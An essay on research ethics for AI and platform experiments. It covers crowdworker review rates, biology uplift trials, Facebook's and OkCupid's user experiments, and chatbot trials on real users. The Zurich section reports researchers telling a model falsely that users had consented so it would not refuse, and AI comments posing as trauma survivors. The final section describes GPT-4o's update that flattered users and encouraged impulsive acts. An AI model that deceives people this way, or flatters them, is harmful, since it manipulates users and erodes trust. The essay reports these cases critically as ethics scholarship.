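Few language technology papers that used crowdworkers have mentioned ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues examined 6,776 papers from three leading conferences in the field between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 of these, or 2%, mentioned IRB review or an exemption, while 122 mentioned payment.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, compared AI papers with work in fields that have studied people for longer. "Data enrichment" means preparing data through tasks that need human judgement. The authors counted how many papers using crowdworkers disclosed ethics review:

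| Venue | Years | Papers disclosing ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR (AI conference) | 2018–2022 | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| NeurIPS (AI conference) | 2018–2021 | 15 of 143 (10%) |
| Springer AI journals | 2018–2021 | 31 of 275 (11%) |
| CHI (conference on human–computer interaction) | 2022 | 28 of 66 (42%) |
| Springer psychology journals | 2021 | 193 of 268 (72%) |

These totals exaggerate the difference. About 95% of the psychology papers studied behaviour, while most of the papers at the two AI conferences used people to evaluate a model's output. If Kaushik and colleagues are right, many of the AI papers had no human subjects and nothing to disclose. Among studies of behaviour alone, the figure was 73% in psychology, 45% at NeurIPS (10 of 22 papers) and zero at ICLR (nine papers). Task type therefore explains only part of the gap, though the AI samples are small.

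In 2021 NeurIPS began using a checklist to ask authors about pay and ethics review. The share of crowdsourcing papers that disclosed pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year, while the share that disclosed ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. Authors can easily look up what they paid, but they may have had no ethics review to report, or may not have known whether they needed one.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. They examined topics such as recruitment, pay and quality control, but not ethics review. Reporting improved over the period, but they found no evidence that a checklist introduced in 2022 caused a substantial immediate improvement. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that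 used them to build datasets.

Besançon and Isenberg (2026), in *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, counted ethics statements in data visualisation papers. Of 189 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved human participants, 26 reported both ethics approval (or an exemption) and informed consent. The publisher requires authors to report both or explain their absence. They stress that a missing statement does not prove missing approval. Investigators had questioned some of Besançon's own papers over missing statements and eventually cleared them.

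Three papers show how differently researchers treat similar work. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), outside raters scored a chatbot's replies to fictional requests for advice. A departmental ethics committee at Ben-Gurion University approved the study, and the raters received £9 an hour and could withdraw. For *MedFabric* (2026), three annotators with biomedical training earned $50 an hour and consented on a call, but the researchers sought no ethics review. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes its annotators as doing "work-for-hire annotation", which did not need IRB review under the institution's guidelines.

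*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) answered "No" to the NeurIPS checklist question about IRB approval because the experts who rated proposed molecules faced no risk. But risk affects how closely an IRB looks at a study, not whether the study has human subjects. A better reason would have been that the ratings were about molecules. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) comes close to applying the symmetry argument literally. Eleven medical experts who reviewed its dataset became co-authors instead of being paid, so the paper reports no outside human subjects.

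### Evaluations that measure people

Some evaluations of AI models are also experiments on people. A human-uplift study, for example, measures how much access to a model changes people's performance at a task. Researchers often use such studies to test whether a model would help someone do harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that a study may not find.

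*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public example in laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recorded which tasks participants completed and collected their chat logs and search histories.

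The researchers wanted to evaluate the model, just as a clinical trial evaluates a drug. But the data was about the participants' performance, so the participants were human subjects under Kaushik and colleagues' analysis. The symmetry argument gives the same result, because replacing a novice with a trained biologist from the research team would have ruined the experiment.

Advarra, a commercial IRB, approved the protocol and every amendment. Participants gave written consent and received hourly pay, with a bonus for finishing. They were told in the recruitment and consent materials that they could withdraw without penalty and keep their pay for time already spent. A separate advisory board considered the ethical risks of publishing the results, including a danger to the public that IRBs generally leave aside, and authorised publication. Two of the study's funders, one of them an industry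 body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board.

A smaller pilot shows that someone can be a worker and a human subject at once. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of this kind of laboratory work. Five, chosen at random, had access to ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. The laboratory's review board approved the project as human-subjects research, and participants gave written consent. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that research without federal funding may not require formal review, but they recommend review anyway to establish that such work is legitimate.

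A company could therefore run the same kind of trial privately and have no duty under the Common Rule to seek IRB review, because the trial would lack federal support. This would be true whether or not the company called it a model evaluation.

The same reasoning applies to human baselines, in which people take a test so that developers can compare a model's score with theirs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state the number of participants and how they recruited them. A baseline score is information about those people's abilities, even if the developer cares only about the model.

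### What protects workers

Kaushik and colleagues argue that people who fall outside the definition of a human subject should instead be protected by rules on employment, workplace safety and other labour practices. This is reasonable for an employee with a contract and a safety officer, but many crowdworkers have neither. Hawkins and Mittelstadt point out that crowdworkers often lack employment contracts and that researchers can reject their work for unclear reasons. They cite estimates that average pay on Mechanical Turk was about $3 an hour, although around three-quarters of its workers were in the United States, where the federal minimum wage is much higher. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) adds that crowdworkers cannot use the lawsuits and official complaints available to employees in many developed countries.

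Conference rules fill a little of this gap. The NeurIPS code of ethics calls for data workers to receive at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. The code can influence researchers who want to publish at NeurIPS, but not a company that keeps its work private.

Fair pay also doesn't protect annotators from distressing material. Shmueli and colleagues recall that annotators of broadcast news at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, reported intense irritation and nightmares about their tasks. In response, the consortium organised activities to relieve stress. An employer can do this without an ethics committee, but an IRB would ask about the risk before the work began. It might also find that repeated exposure to violent or hateful text poses more than minimal risk, which would rule out expedited review.

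The contractors in the example case, who provoke bad answers from the warmer chatbot, face the same risk. If the company keeps the transcripts only to correct the chatbot, the contractors are workers, because the information comes from them but is about the model. They are still workers if the company also records their mood to offer them breaks or counselling. They become human subjects if it analyses those records to learn how hostile or affectionate chatbots affect people in general. Some early testers of ChatGPT's voice mode spoke to it as if they shared a bond. They too would have become human subjects, without doing anything differently, if someone had studied their attachment for that purpose.

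Without federal support, the company would not need an IRB in any of these situations. The contractors would rely for protection on their contract, any labour law that covers them and the company's policies. Legal permission to probe the system protects them from a different risk, being sued or prosecuted for doing so. The company could still promise in the contract, as Hong and colleagues promised their participants, that anyone may stop without losing pay for the hours already worked.

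## A/B tests and experiments on platform users

Unlike the contractors who try to break a chatbot, users in an A/B test are unpaid and usually don't know that they are part of a test. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, a 2022 review, reports that social media platforms do not ask users to consent to such tests and rarely tell users about them. No protections for human subjects apply, although the risk is usually minimal. In the summer of 2014, the public learned about experiments at Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, and lawyers and ethicists began to argue over whether these were ordinary business.

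### Facebook's experiment on emotion

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on its main page. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether people pick up emotions from friends' posts without seeing them in person. Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time.

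Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. When users in one group loaded the feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. A second group lost negative posts in the same way. The omitted posts stayed on friends' own pages and could appear in the feed later. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The controls were separate because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones.

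When Facebook left out positive posts, users wrote about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per ten thousand. When it left out negative posts, they wrote about seven fewer negative words and six more positive words per ten thousand. People who posted wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people.

Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions can spread through text alone. But they measured word choice, and a person can write a gloomier post without feeling gloomier. They argued that users copying the words they saw cannot be the whole explanation, because users who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words.

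The study had both a business purpose and a scientific one. The paper presents it as one of the tests Facebook runs continually to make the feed more engaging, and one result was of commercial interest, since users shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words. But the title, hypotheses and discussion are about human emotion, so it is hard to deny that the team designed the study to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which is the Common Rule's test for research.

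### Why no ethics committee reviewed it

According to *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik's book on social research in the digital age, the two main complaints about the study were that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed its ethics.

The paper described users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy, which is required to open an account, as "constituting informed consent for this research". This claim is weak because informed consent under the Common Rule generally requires researchers to describe the study and its risks to people who can then refuse, and a policy accepted at sign-up cannot describe a study that does not exist yet.

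Cornell's IRB did not review the Facebook study because it concluded that Hancock, a Cornell researcher, was not directly engaged in human research. According to Cornell's statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Facebook conducted the research independently, and Hancock saw results but never the data. Cornell's researchers only took part in initial discussions, analyzed the results and helped with the paper.

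This follows the logic of the federal rules, under which an institution's duties depend on what its own employees do. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and someone who helps to choose what happens to 689,003 people has arguably done more to them than someone who later analyses their data. Accounts of what the authors told the journal also differ. Retraction Watch quotes the paper's editor, Susan Fiske, as recalling a letter that claimed Cornell's approval to use a "pre-existing dataset". According to the journal's later notice, the authors had stated that the project fell outside Cornell's programme because Facebook ran it "for internal purposes".

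That notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, appeared in July 2014. In it, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

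The law professor James Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, describes a more general danger he calls "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution avoids review and consent by handing enough of the work to an unregulated one. This resembles the loopholes for crowdworker data, except that here a university and a company divide the work.

Similar reasoning still appears in published work. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination* (2024) used the A/B testing tool of Meta, Facebook's parent company, to compare advertisements in six countries without asking anyone for consent. The University of Texas at Austin's IRB accepted the lack of consent because the researchers saw only aggregate figures and Meta handled every interaction. Unlike Cornell's board, the Texas board examined the study, and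 it classed the study as exempt.

In October 2014, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced changes to the company's research procedures in a post called *Research at Facebook*. Studies of particular groups or of deeply personal matters such as emotions would get closer review, and work with academics would get further review. A panel of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would examine these projects. These criteria would have covered the 2012 study whether or not anyone called it a contribution to general knowledge, which is an advantage over the Common Rule's test. But the reviewers worked for the company whose studies they were judging, and Facebook could change the guidelines at any time.

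### OkCupid's three experiments

OkCupid disclosed its experiments voluntarily, as a defence of Facebook. Rudder (2014), in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, told readers that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time. Christian Rudder was one of the site's founders, and he described three of its own:

- On 15 January 2013 the site removed all photographs for seven hours and compared the day with a normal Tuesday. When the pictures came back, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations that had started without them, and many of those conversations died.
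- The site hid the text of some profiles half the time. Comparing the ratings, Rudder put the text's share of the impression a profile makes at less than 10%.
- The site told pairs with a 30% match score that they were a 90% match. They sent each other more first messages and were more likely to exchange at least four, OkCupid's measure of a real conversation. It also told some good matches that they were bad ones.

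The last of these differs from an ordinary product test because OkCupid gave users false information about their matches, which were what they had come to the site for. It told them the correct scores afterwards. In the interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, Zwillich and Rudder discuss whether this went beyond ordinary adjustments to the site. Rudder placed it at the far end of a continuum with routine changes to the matching formula, but still within "normal business".

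Its purpose was also mixed, because OkCupid tested its product by studying people. The company wanted to know whether its formula worked, so it examined whether being told they are compatible makes people like each other. The result is uncertain, since four messages may show only that users trusted the score enough to give each other a chance.

### The Maryland argument

Neither company had federal money for its experiments, so the Common Rule did not bind them directly. In September 2014 Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, who both taught law at the University of Maryland, argued that a state law did. MediaPost reported that their letter to the Maryland attorney general, Douglas Gansler, accused both companies of a "blatant violation of Maryland law". In *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* (2014), Grimmelmann accepted that companies may experiment but insisted that informed consent and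 IRB review are "the law".

The law is Maryland's House Bill 917, in force since October 2002. Under its text, as set out in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025), anyone conducting research using a human subject must follow the federal regulations. This applies to all such research, "notwithstanding" any federal provision that limits the regulations to certain research. The professors' argument on funding is strong. In a 2002 letter to the governor, J. Joseph Curran Jr., then the state's Attorney General, also read the bill as closing the gap for research without federal support.

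The dispute is over the word "research", which the Maryland law uses in its federal sense. Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 917* shows that an earlier draft had its own definition, based on "general knowledge", which legislators replaced with a reference to the federal one. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* argues that Facebook wanted to improve its service, not to contribute to generalizable knowledge. It adds that, on Grimmelmann's reading, a company would need an IRB to test two headlines or run a Coke and Pepsi taste test.

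The examples are weaker objections than they seem. A publisher who tests two headlines to see which does better on one article is not seeking general knowledge, so the definition already excludes that test. Techdirt is right that a company does not make something research by calling it that, and Grimmelmann put too much weight on the Facebook lawyer's repeated use of the word. Better evidence that Facebook's study was research is that a team including two university researchers tested a theory of emotion and published the answer in a scientific journal. The study would still count as research if it also aimed to improve the service, because the definition covers work designed to "contribute" to general knowledge. The case against OkCupid is weaker, since it published its findings in a light-hearted blog post and could describe most of them as facts about its own site.

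Even if the law covered Facebook's study, it might not have required consent. An IRB can waive consent for some minimal-risk studies, and the federal exemptions still apply in Maryland. But the law would have required someone other than the investigators to decide whether a waiver or exemption applied. Curran's letter interprets the law as requiring a reasonable process for judging exemptions, and quotes federal advice that investigators should not make that judgement alone.

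It is also unclear whether the statute covers research conducted outside Maryland. Its text does not limit where the research happens, but the state Attorney General's office describes it as applying to research "conducted in Maryland". A court would have to decide whether engineers in California conduct research in Maryland when they alter the feed of someone in Baltimore.

The professors also asked both companies for the minutes of their IRB meetings, which the law gives anyone the right to see. According to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, Facebook refused and OkCupid did not answer, which Grimmelmann took as an admission that they had no IRBs. Facebook replied that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland law applied to research "conducted under these circumstances", but said it was taking "a hard look" at its internal processes.

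Gansler promised to review the allegations and said he wanted to talk to the companies. No enforcement action seems to have followed, and no court has tested the argument. He may have had little legal recourse, because the law lets the attorney general seek an injunction or other relief to prevent unlawful research, and Gansler understood that the companies had already stopped. He also could not have sued if a federal agency had decided that no investigation was warranted.

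Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 13-2004* shows that the enforcement provision is still in the 2026 code. The Common Rule itself does not bind the example company, but if some of its 200,000 users live in Maryland and the comparison is designed partly to learn how warmth affects people, the attorney general could argue, perhaps while the experiment is still running, that it needs an IRB's approval.

### The A/B illusion

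Michelle Meyer, a scholar of law and research ethics, thought that many critics of Facebook had the ethics backwards. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) called their mistake the "A/B illusion". Critics see risk and abuse of power when powerful people test two versions of something by giving each to half the people, but there is little objection when powerful people impose untested changes on everyone, which they do all the time. In a newspaper article with Christopher Chabris, Meyer (2015) argued that running the test without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing one version on everybody based on intuition.

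Pearson Education randomly gave schools one of three versions of its teaching software, two with different encouraging messages and one with none. Critics condemned the test, although nobody had complained about the old software, which also had no messages. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have followed its instincts and given everyone a worse version with messages.

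*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of whether people judge this way, with 5,873 online workers, mobile-phone users and healthcare staff. Each participant read that a decision-maker had adopted policy A, adopted policy B or run an experiment comparing them, and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

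In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director trying to reduce infections. Printing safety precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average, putting them on posters scored 4.35, and an experiment comparing the two scored 2.74. Healthcare staff answered similarly, so the reaction is not simply due to ignorance about trials.

Another 2,270 people each read about one of seven topics outside hospitals. The table gives the percentage who called the decision inappropriate. The last column is the sum of the figures for the two policies.

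| Topic | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 | 24.3 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| Poverty alleviation | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 | 39.9 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 39.5 |

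In every row, more people objected to the experiment than to either policy. Average ratings for the experiment were also significantly lower on every topic except basic income.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected that this pattern can arise even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose a host serves guests a dessert with either dairy or peanuts, chosen at random. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% have reason to object to the random choice, though only 30% would object to each dessert alone. The last column of the table shows how much opposition this could explain. Opposition to the experiment almost never exceeds the sum of opposition to the two policies, and on poverty alleviation it does so by only 0.3 points. However, the sum is an upper limit on what this can explain, because some people would dislike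 both policies.

To estimate the overlap, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new participants to rate both policies in each pair, and used the correlation between their answers to match up ratings from the original data. The lower rating in each matched pair averaged 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiment, so the aversion disappeared for these seven topics. Meyer and colleagues disagreed that this was a correction, and preferred to call it an additional exercise that combined new data with some of theirs.

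The reanalysis did not cover the hospital scenario or another about a doctor comparing two blood-pressure drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues think these scenarios varied more than whether there was an experiment. In their view, a director who tests badges against posters is withholding one potentially life-saving reminder from each patient for no stated reason, and a doctor who runs a trial appears unsure how to treat patients and may be breaking the law. These criticisms are fair, but real experiments look similar from outside. A company that runs an A/B test reveals that it is unsure which version is better and that it could have given everyone the other version.

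The same three critics reported six studies of corporate experiments in *Critical Condition*. People who found every policy in an experiment acceptable also accepted the experiment, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. People who found one policy unacceptable also objected to the experiment, but less than to the policy itself.

Meyer's group replied with studies in which the same people rated both policies and the experiment, which removes the need to estimate overlap. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) found that people often objected to an experiment although they approved of both policies. This design addresses the point about desserts, but not the complaint that the stories differ in other ways.

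Mazar and colleagues later repeated one of the original studies directly and ran six others with changed scenarios. They concluded that the aversion "is neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that the direct repetition reproduced the effect perfectly. The other six differed from the originals in several ways at once, including the number of questions and the number of hospitals each person judged. The effect therefore seems real in some scenarios, especially medical ones, but nobody has shown that people dislike experiments in general.

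The illusion concerns comparisons of two unobjectionable policies, so Facebook and OkCupid are not clean examples of it. Few users would approve if OkCupid gave everyone false match scores, and Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the anger at both companies to this kind of objection to the policy being tested. Facebook has a stronger defense than OkCupid, because its formula was already choosing which posts people saw and nobody knew how that affected their mood. Still, a policy of hiding friends' happy posts from everyone would probably have been unpopular too.

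### The word "experiment"

The 2019 studies do not show whether people disliked experiments themselves or the word "experiment". Their descriptions of a comparison generally included the phrase "run an experiment", but their descriptions of a single policy never used the word, even though an untested policy also has unknown effects.

Participants' explanations suggest that the word "experiment" mattered. In four of the studies, 24% of those who read about an experiment complained about people being "guinea pigs" or something similar, while only one of the 791 who read about a single policy did. Another complaint, that nobody had asked the patients for consent or told them about the experiment, came from 18%, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have had strong negative associations with the language of experiments.

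In one variation, patients at a walk-in clinic saw whichever doctor was free, and each doctor always prescribed the same drug, so chance decided who got which drug even without an experiment. The gap in ratings shrank by about 30%. Random treatment therefore does not fully explain the gap, and the rest could come from the word "experiment" or from unease about deliberate testing. To separate these, researchers would need to describe the same comparison to two groups, as "an experiment" to one and as, say, "trying both and keeping the better one" to the other.

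If people object mainly to the word "experiment", a company can avoid most objections by calling the same test a "gradual rollout". Public anger would then be a poor guide for regulators deciding which tests need scrutiny, because it would fall on the companies that describe their tests most frankly. If people object to deliberate testing itself, the new name will prevent objections only until they learn what the company did.

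### Should an ethics committee review commercial A/B tests?

The case for review is that the company chooses the versions, stands to profit from one of them and decides which effects to measure, while users can't refuse a test they know nothing about. An outside committee could ask questions that the product team has little reason to raise. The only selection condition given in Facebook's paper was that people viewed the site in English, so the sample could have included people with depression. The reported average effects were small, but a few people can be strongly affected even when the average is small.

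One argument against requiring review of A/B tests is that the requirement would cover comparing two versions of a product but not simply changing the product. A company that had to wait for a committee before giving a new version to half its users could give it to all of them without asking anyone. More people would then face the risk, and the company would learn less. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, goes further and argues that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical duty to experiment. Another objection is that companies run a large number of tests, most of them as harmless as a change of font.

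Whether a new version needs review should depend on its risk rather than on whether users are randomly assigned to it. A company would then need the same review for a version that might harm people whether it planned to test it or simply launch it. Someone would still have to decide which versions are risky. A list of sensitive subjects, like the one Facebook adopted in 2014, could help sort most of them quickly, but it would miss harms that nobody expected.

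Whether the test protects people depends on what the example company would do without it. If it would otherwise release the warmer chatbot to everyone, the test protects people, because half of them keep the old version and the company may discover harm in time. If it would otherwise keep the old version, the test exposes 100,000 people to the warmer one, and Meyer's argument supports it much less. Her argument also assumes that neither version is known to be worse. Staff who warn that a chatbot flatters people, as some at OpenAI did about HH, weaken that assumption before the test begins.

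A committee could ask the company to start with 10,000 users in each group. At the rates OpenAI reported, about seven people in each group would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the company could reliably detect an increase only if the warmer version roughly tripled that number. The committee could also ask the company to leave out users who already seem distressed. This would protect them for two weeks, but the company would not learn how the warmer version affects them before releasing it to everyone. The committee could instead ask for a rule to stop early if cases rise and a notice to users afterwards, like the one OkCupid sent, which would have much smaller drawbacks.

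## Experiments with chatbots on real users

Facebook's experiment changed which posts people saw from their friends, but an organisation that experiments with a chatbot can change the words people read. The mental-health service Koko, a team at the University of Zurich, and OpenAI have all tried out language models on real people, with very different kinds of review. OpenAI appears three times in the table because it updated ChatGPT, studied its logs and ran the 28-day trial with MIT.

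| Activity | Organiser's description | Ethics review | What people knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koko's use of AI in support messages | Mental health support | None | A notice at sign-up, according to the founder, and a line in the message | Public criticism |
| Zurich's AI comments on Reddit | Experiment | University committee, advice only | Nothing until afterwards | Formal warning, legal demands, no publication |
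| OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT | Product update, after an A/B test | None mentioned | No advance announcement | Withdrawal within days |
| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT logs | On-platform data analysis | None mentioned | No specific notice mentioned, except to people who took a survey | Publication |
| OpenAI and MIT's trial | Randomised controlled trial | Outside IRB | Full consent procedure | Publication |

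### Koko and the word "exempt"

Koko is a service whose users send each other messages of emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to support about 4,000 people. Morris told Gizmodo Australia that a person and the model wrote the messages together, so users were not chatting with the AI directly. These messages were labeled as "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

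According to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, Morris claimed that people rated messages written with a machine's help significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. But he wrote that once people learned a machine had helped, "it didn't work", because simulated empathy feels "weird, empty". He reported these results in a series of tweets, which don't give enough detail to judge how sound the comparison was.

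It is unclear how much users understood. Morris said Koko had explained the AI's role when people signed up, yet his tweet implies that some found out later. Perhaps they had forgotten the explanation, or didn't realise how much of a message "Koko Bot" might have written. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that users could opt out only by not reading the message, which meant giving up a reply to their request for help.

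According to *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Morris believed that the experiment was exempt from informed-consent requirements. Gizmodo reported that the experiment neither needed nor received IRB approval. If Koko had no federal support for the work, the Common Rule probably required neither informed consent nor IRB approval. But "exempt" is misleading here, because a company outside the rule may never have checked its study against the listed exemptions. If the rule had applied, the exemption for benign behavioural interventions would have required users to agree in advance.

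Whether the FDA's rules applied to Koko's software would depend on whether Koko intended it to treat a disease. Koko's own description suggested that it did not. On the chat platform Discord, Koko promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you", not with therapists or counsellors, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. That wording may have helped to keep the service outside medical regulation, but it also gave users less reason to expect a machine. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that people with mental health problems need the protection of clear consent and review by an independent committee. His argument is based on their vulnerability, so it applies however the service is described.

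### The Zurich study on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes or seriously challenges their view, they award its writer a "delta". Researchers who study persuasion therefore have a public record of when people say they have changed their minds.

Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, says the Zurich project ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The team's accounts posted 1,783 AI-generated comments during that time, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The comments received 137 deltas, about one for every 13.

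The accounts posed as people with relevant experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a second model read the earlier posts of the person whose view was under discussion and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The team used these guesses to tailor the argument.

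The instructions for the guessing model falsely said that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The researchers probably wrote this to keep the model from refusing the task. Using the word "consent" did not change the users' legal position, but it may have helped the researchers get past a safeguard in the software.

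An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project beforehand and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that such advice is not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for their project. The researchers then broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and did not tell users in advance.

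Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, published by the University of Melbourne, adds that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the team never sought approval for its later switch to personalised replies. The committee therefore approved only an earlier design of the study. An IRB reviewing a study under the Common Rule can require changes and refuse approval, while the Zurich committee could only make recommendations.

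### The researchers' defence

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a statement in which the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that telling people an AI had written the comments would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful. Their draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion with deceptive content on an unprecedented scale.

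A study of covert persuasion is less realistic if participants know about it, but this justifies deceiving them only if a more honest design could not answer the question. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer interviewed for RNZ's *Research, ethics, and artificial intelligence* (2025), pointed to such a design used by OpenAI. The company generated replies to existing threads from the same forum, then asked people to score both the generated and human replies without telling them which were which.

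OpenAI's design is not a complete substitute, because people can rate an argument as persuasive without changing their own minds. The Zurich team could also have asked the forum's moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. The moderators could have agreed to a period of undisclosed testing on the forum's behalf, or negotiated limits such as a ban on invented trauma. They might well have refused, but that is a poor reason not to ask.

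The experiment was also less realistic than it seemed. Pursuit criticises the study for not controlling for bots, trolls, deleted posts or how the forum's reward system works. If some deltas came from bots or from people who were not arguing sincerely, the team went without consent for the sake of realism and still could not tell how many people it had persuaded.

### Reddit's response and the unpublished paper

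The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. They said the university had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator but had defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed that deceiving people without consent was low risk. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab worried that people may stop taking part in the forum if they suspect they are arguing with bots.

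Gilbert's point is hard to fit into ordinary ethics review because a forum can lose the trust that makes it useful without any single user suffering much. SACHRP had expected most IRBs to disregard harms to groups in AI research, so a US committee might have missed this harm too.

Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The company banned the accounts and said it was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. Lee said Reddit had not known about the experiment, although a spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Both statements can be true, because a platform can detect a fake account without knowing who runs it or why.

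The researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it intended to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before researchers experimented on them. Withholding the paper denied the team the reward of publication, but it also kept other scientists from properly examining the results of a study that had deceived users.

### What OpenAI's A/B test missed

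OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update to its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April, the day before the moderators' announcement. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In a longer account a few days later, it said that besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

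Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the update, but the company measured feedback clicks, preferences and usage patterns, which mainly show whether people like a chatbot and keep using it. A chatbot can do well on these measures by flattering its users.

The training had a similar weakness, because it also used feedback clicks to score the model's answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Because the model was trained partly to win users' approval, and the test also measured approval, even a much larger test of the same kind would probably have produced the same encouraging result.

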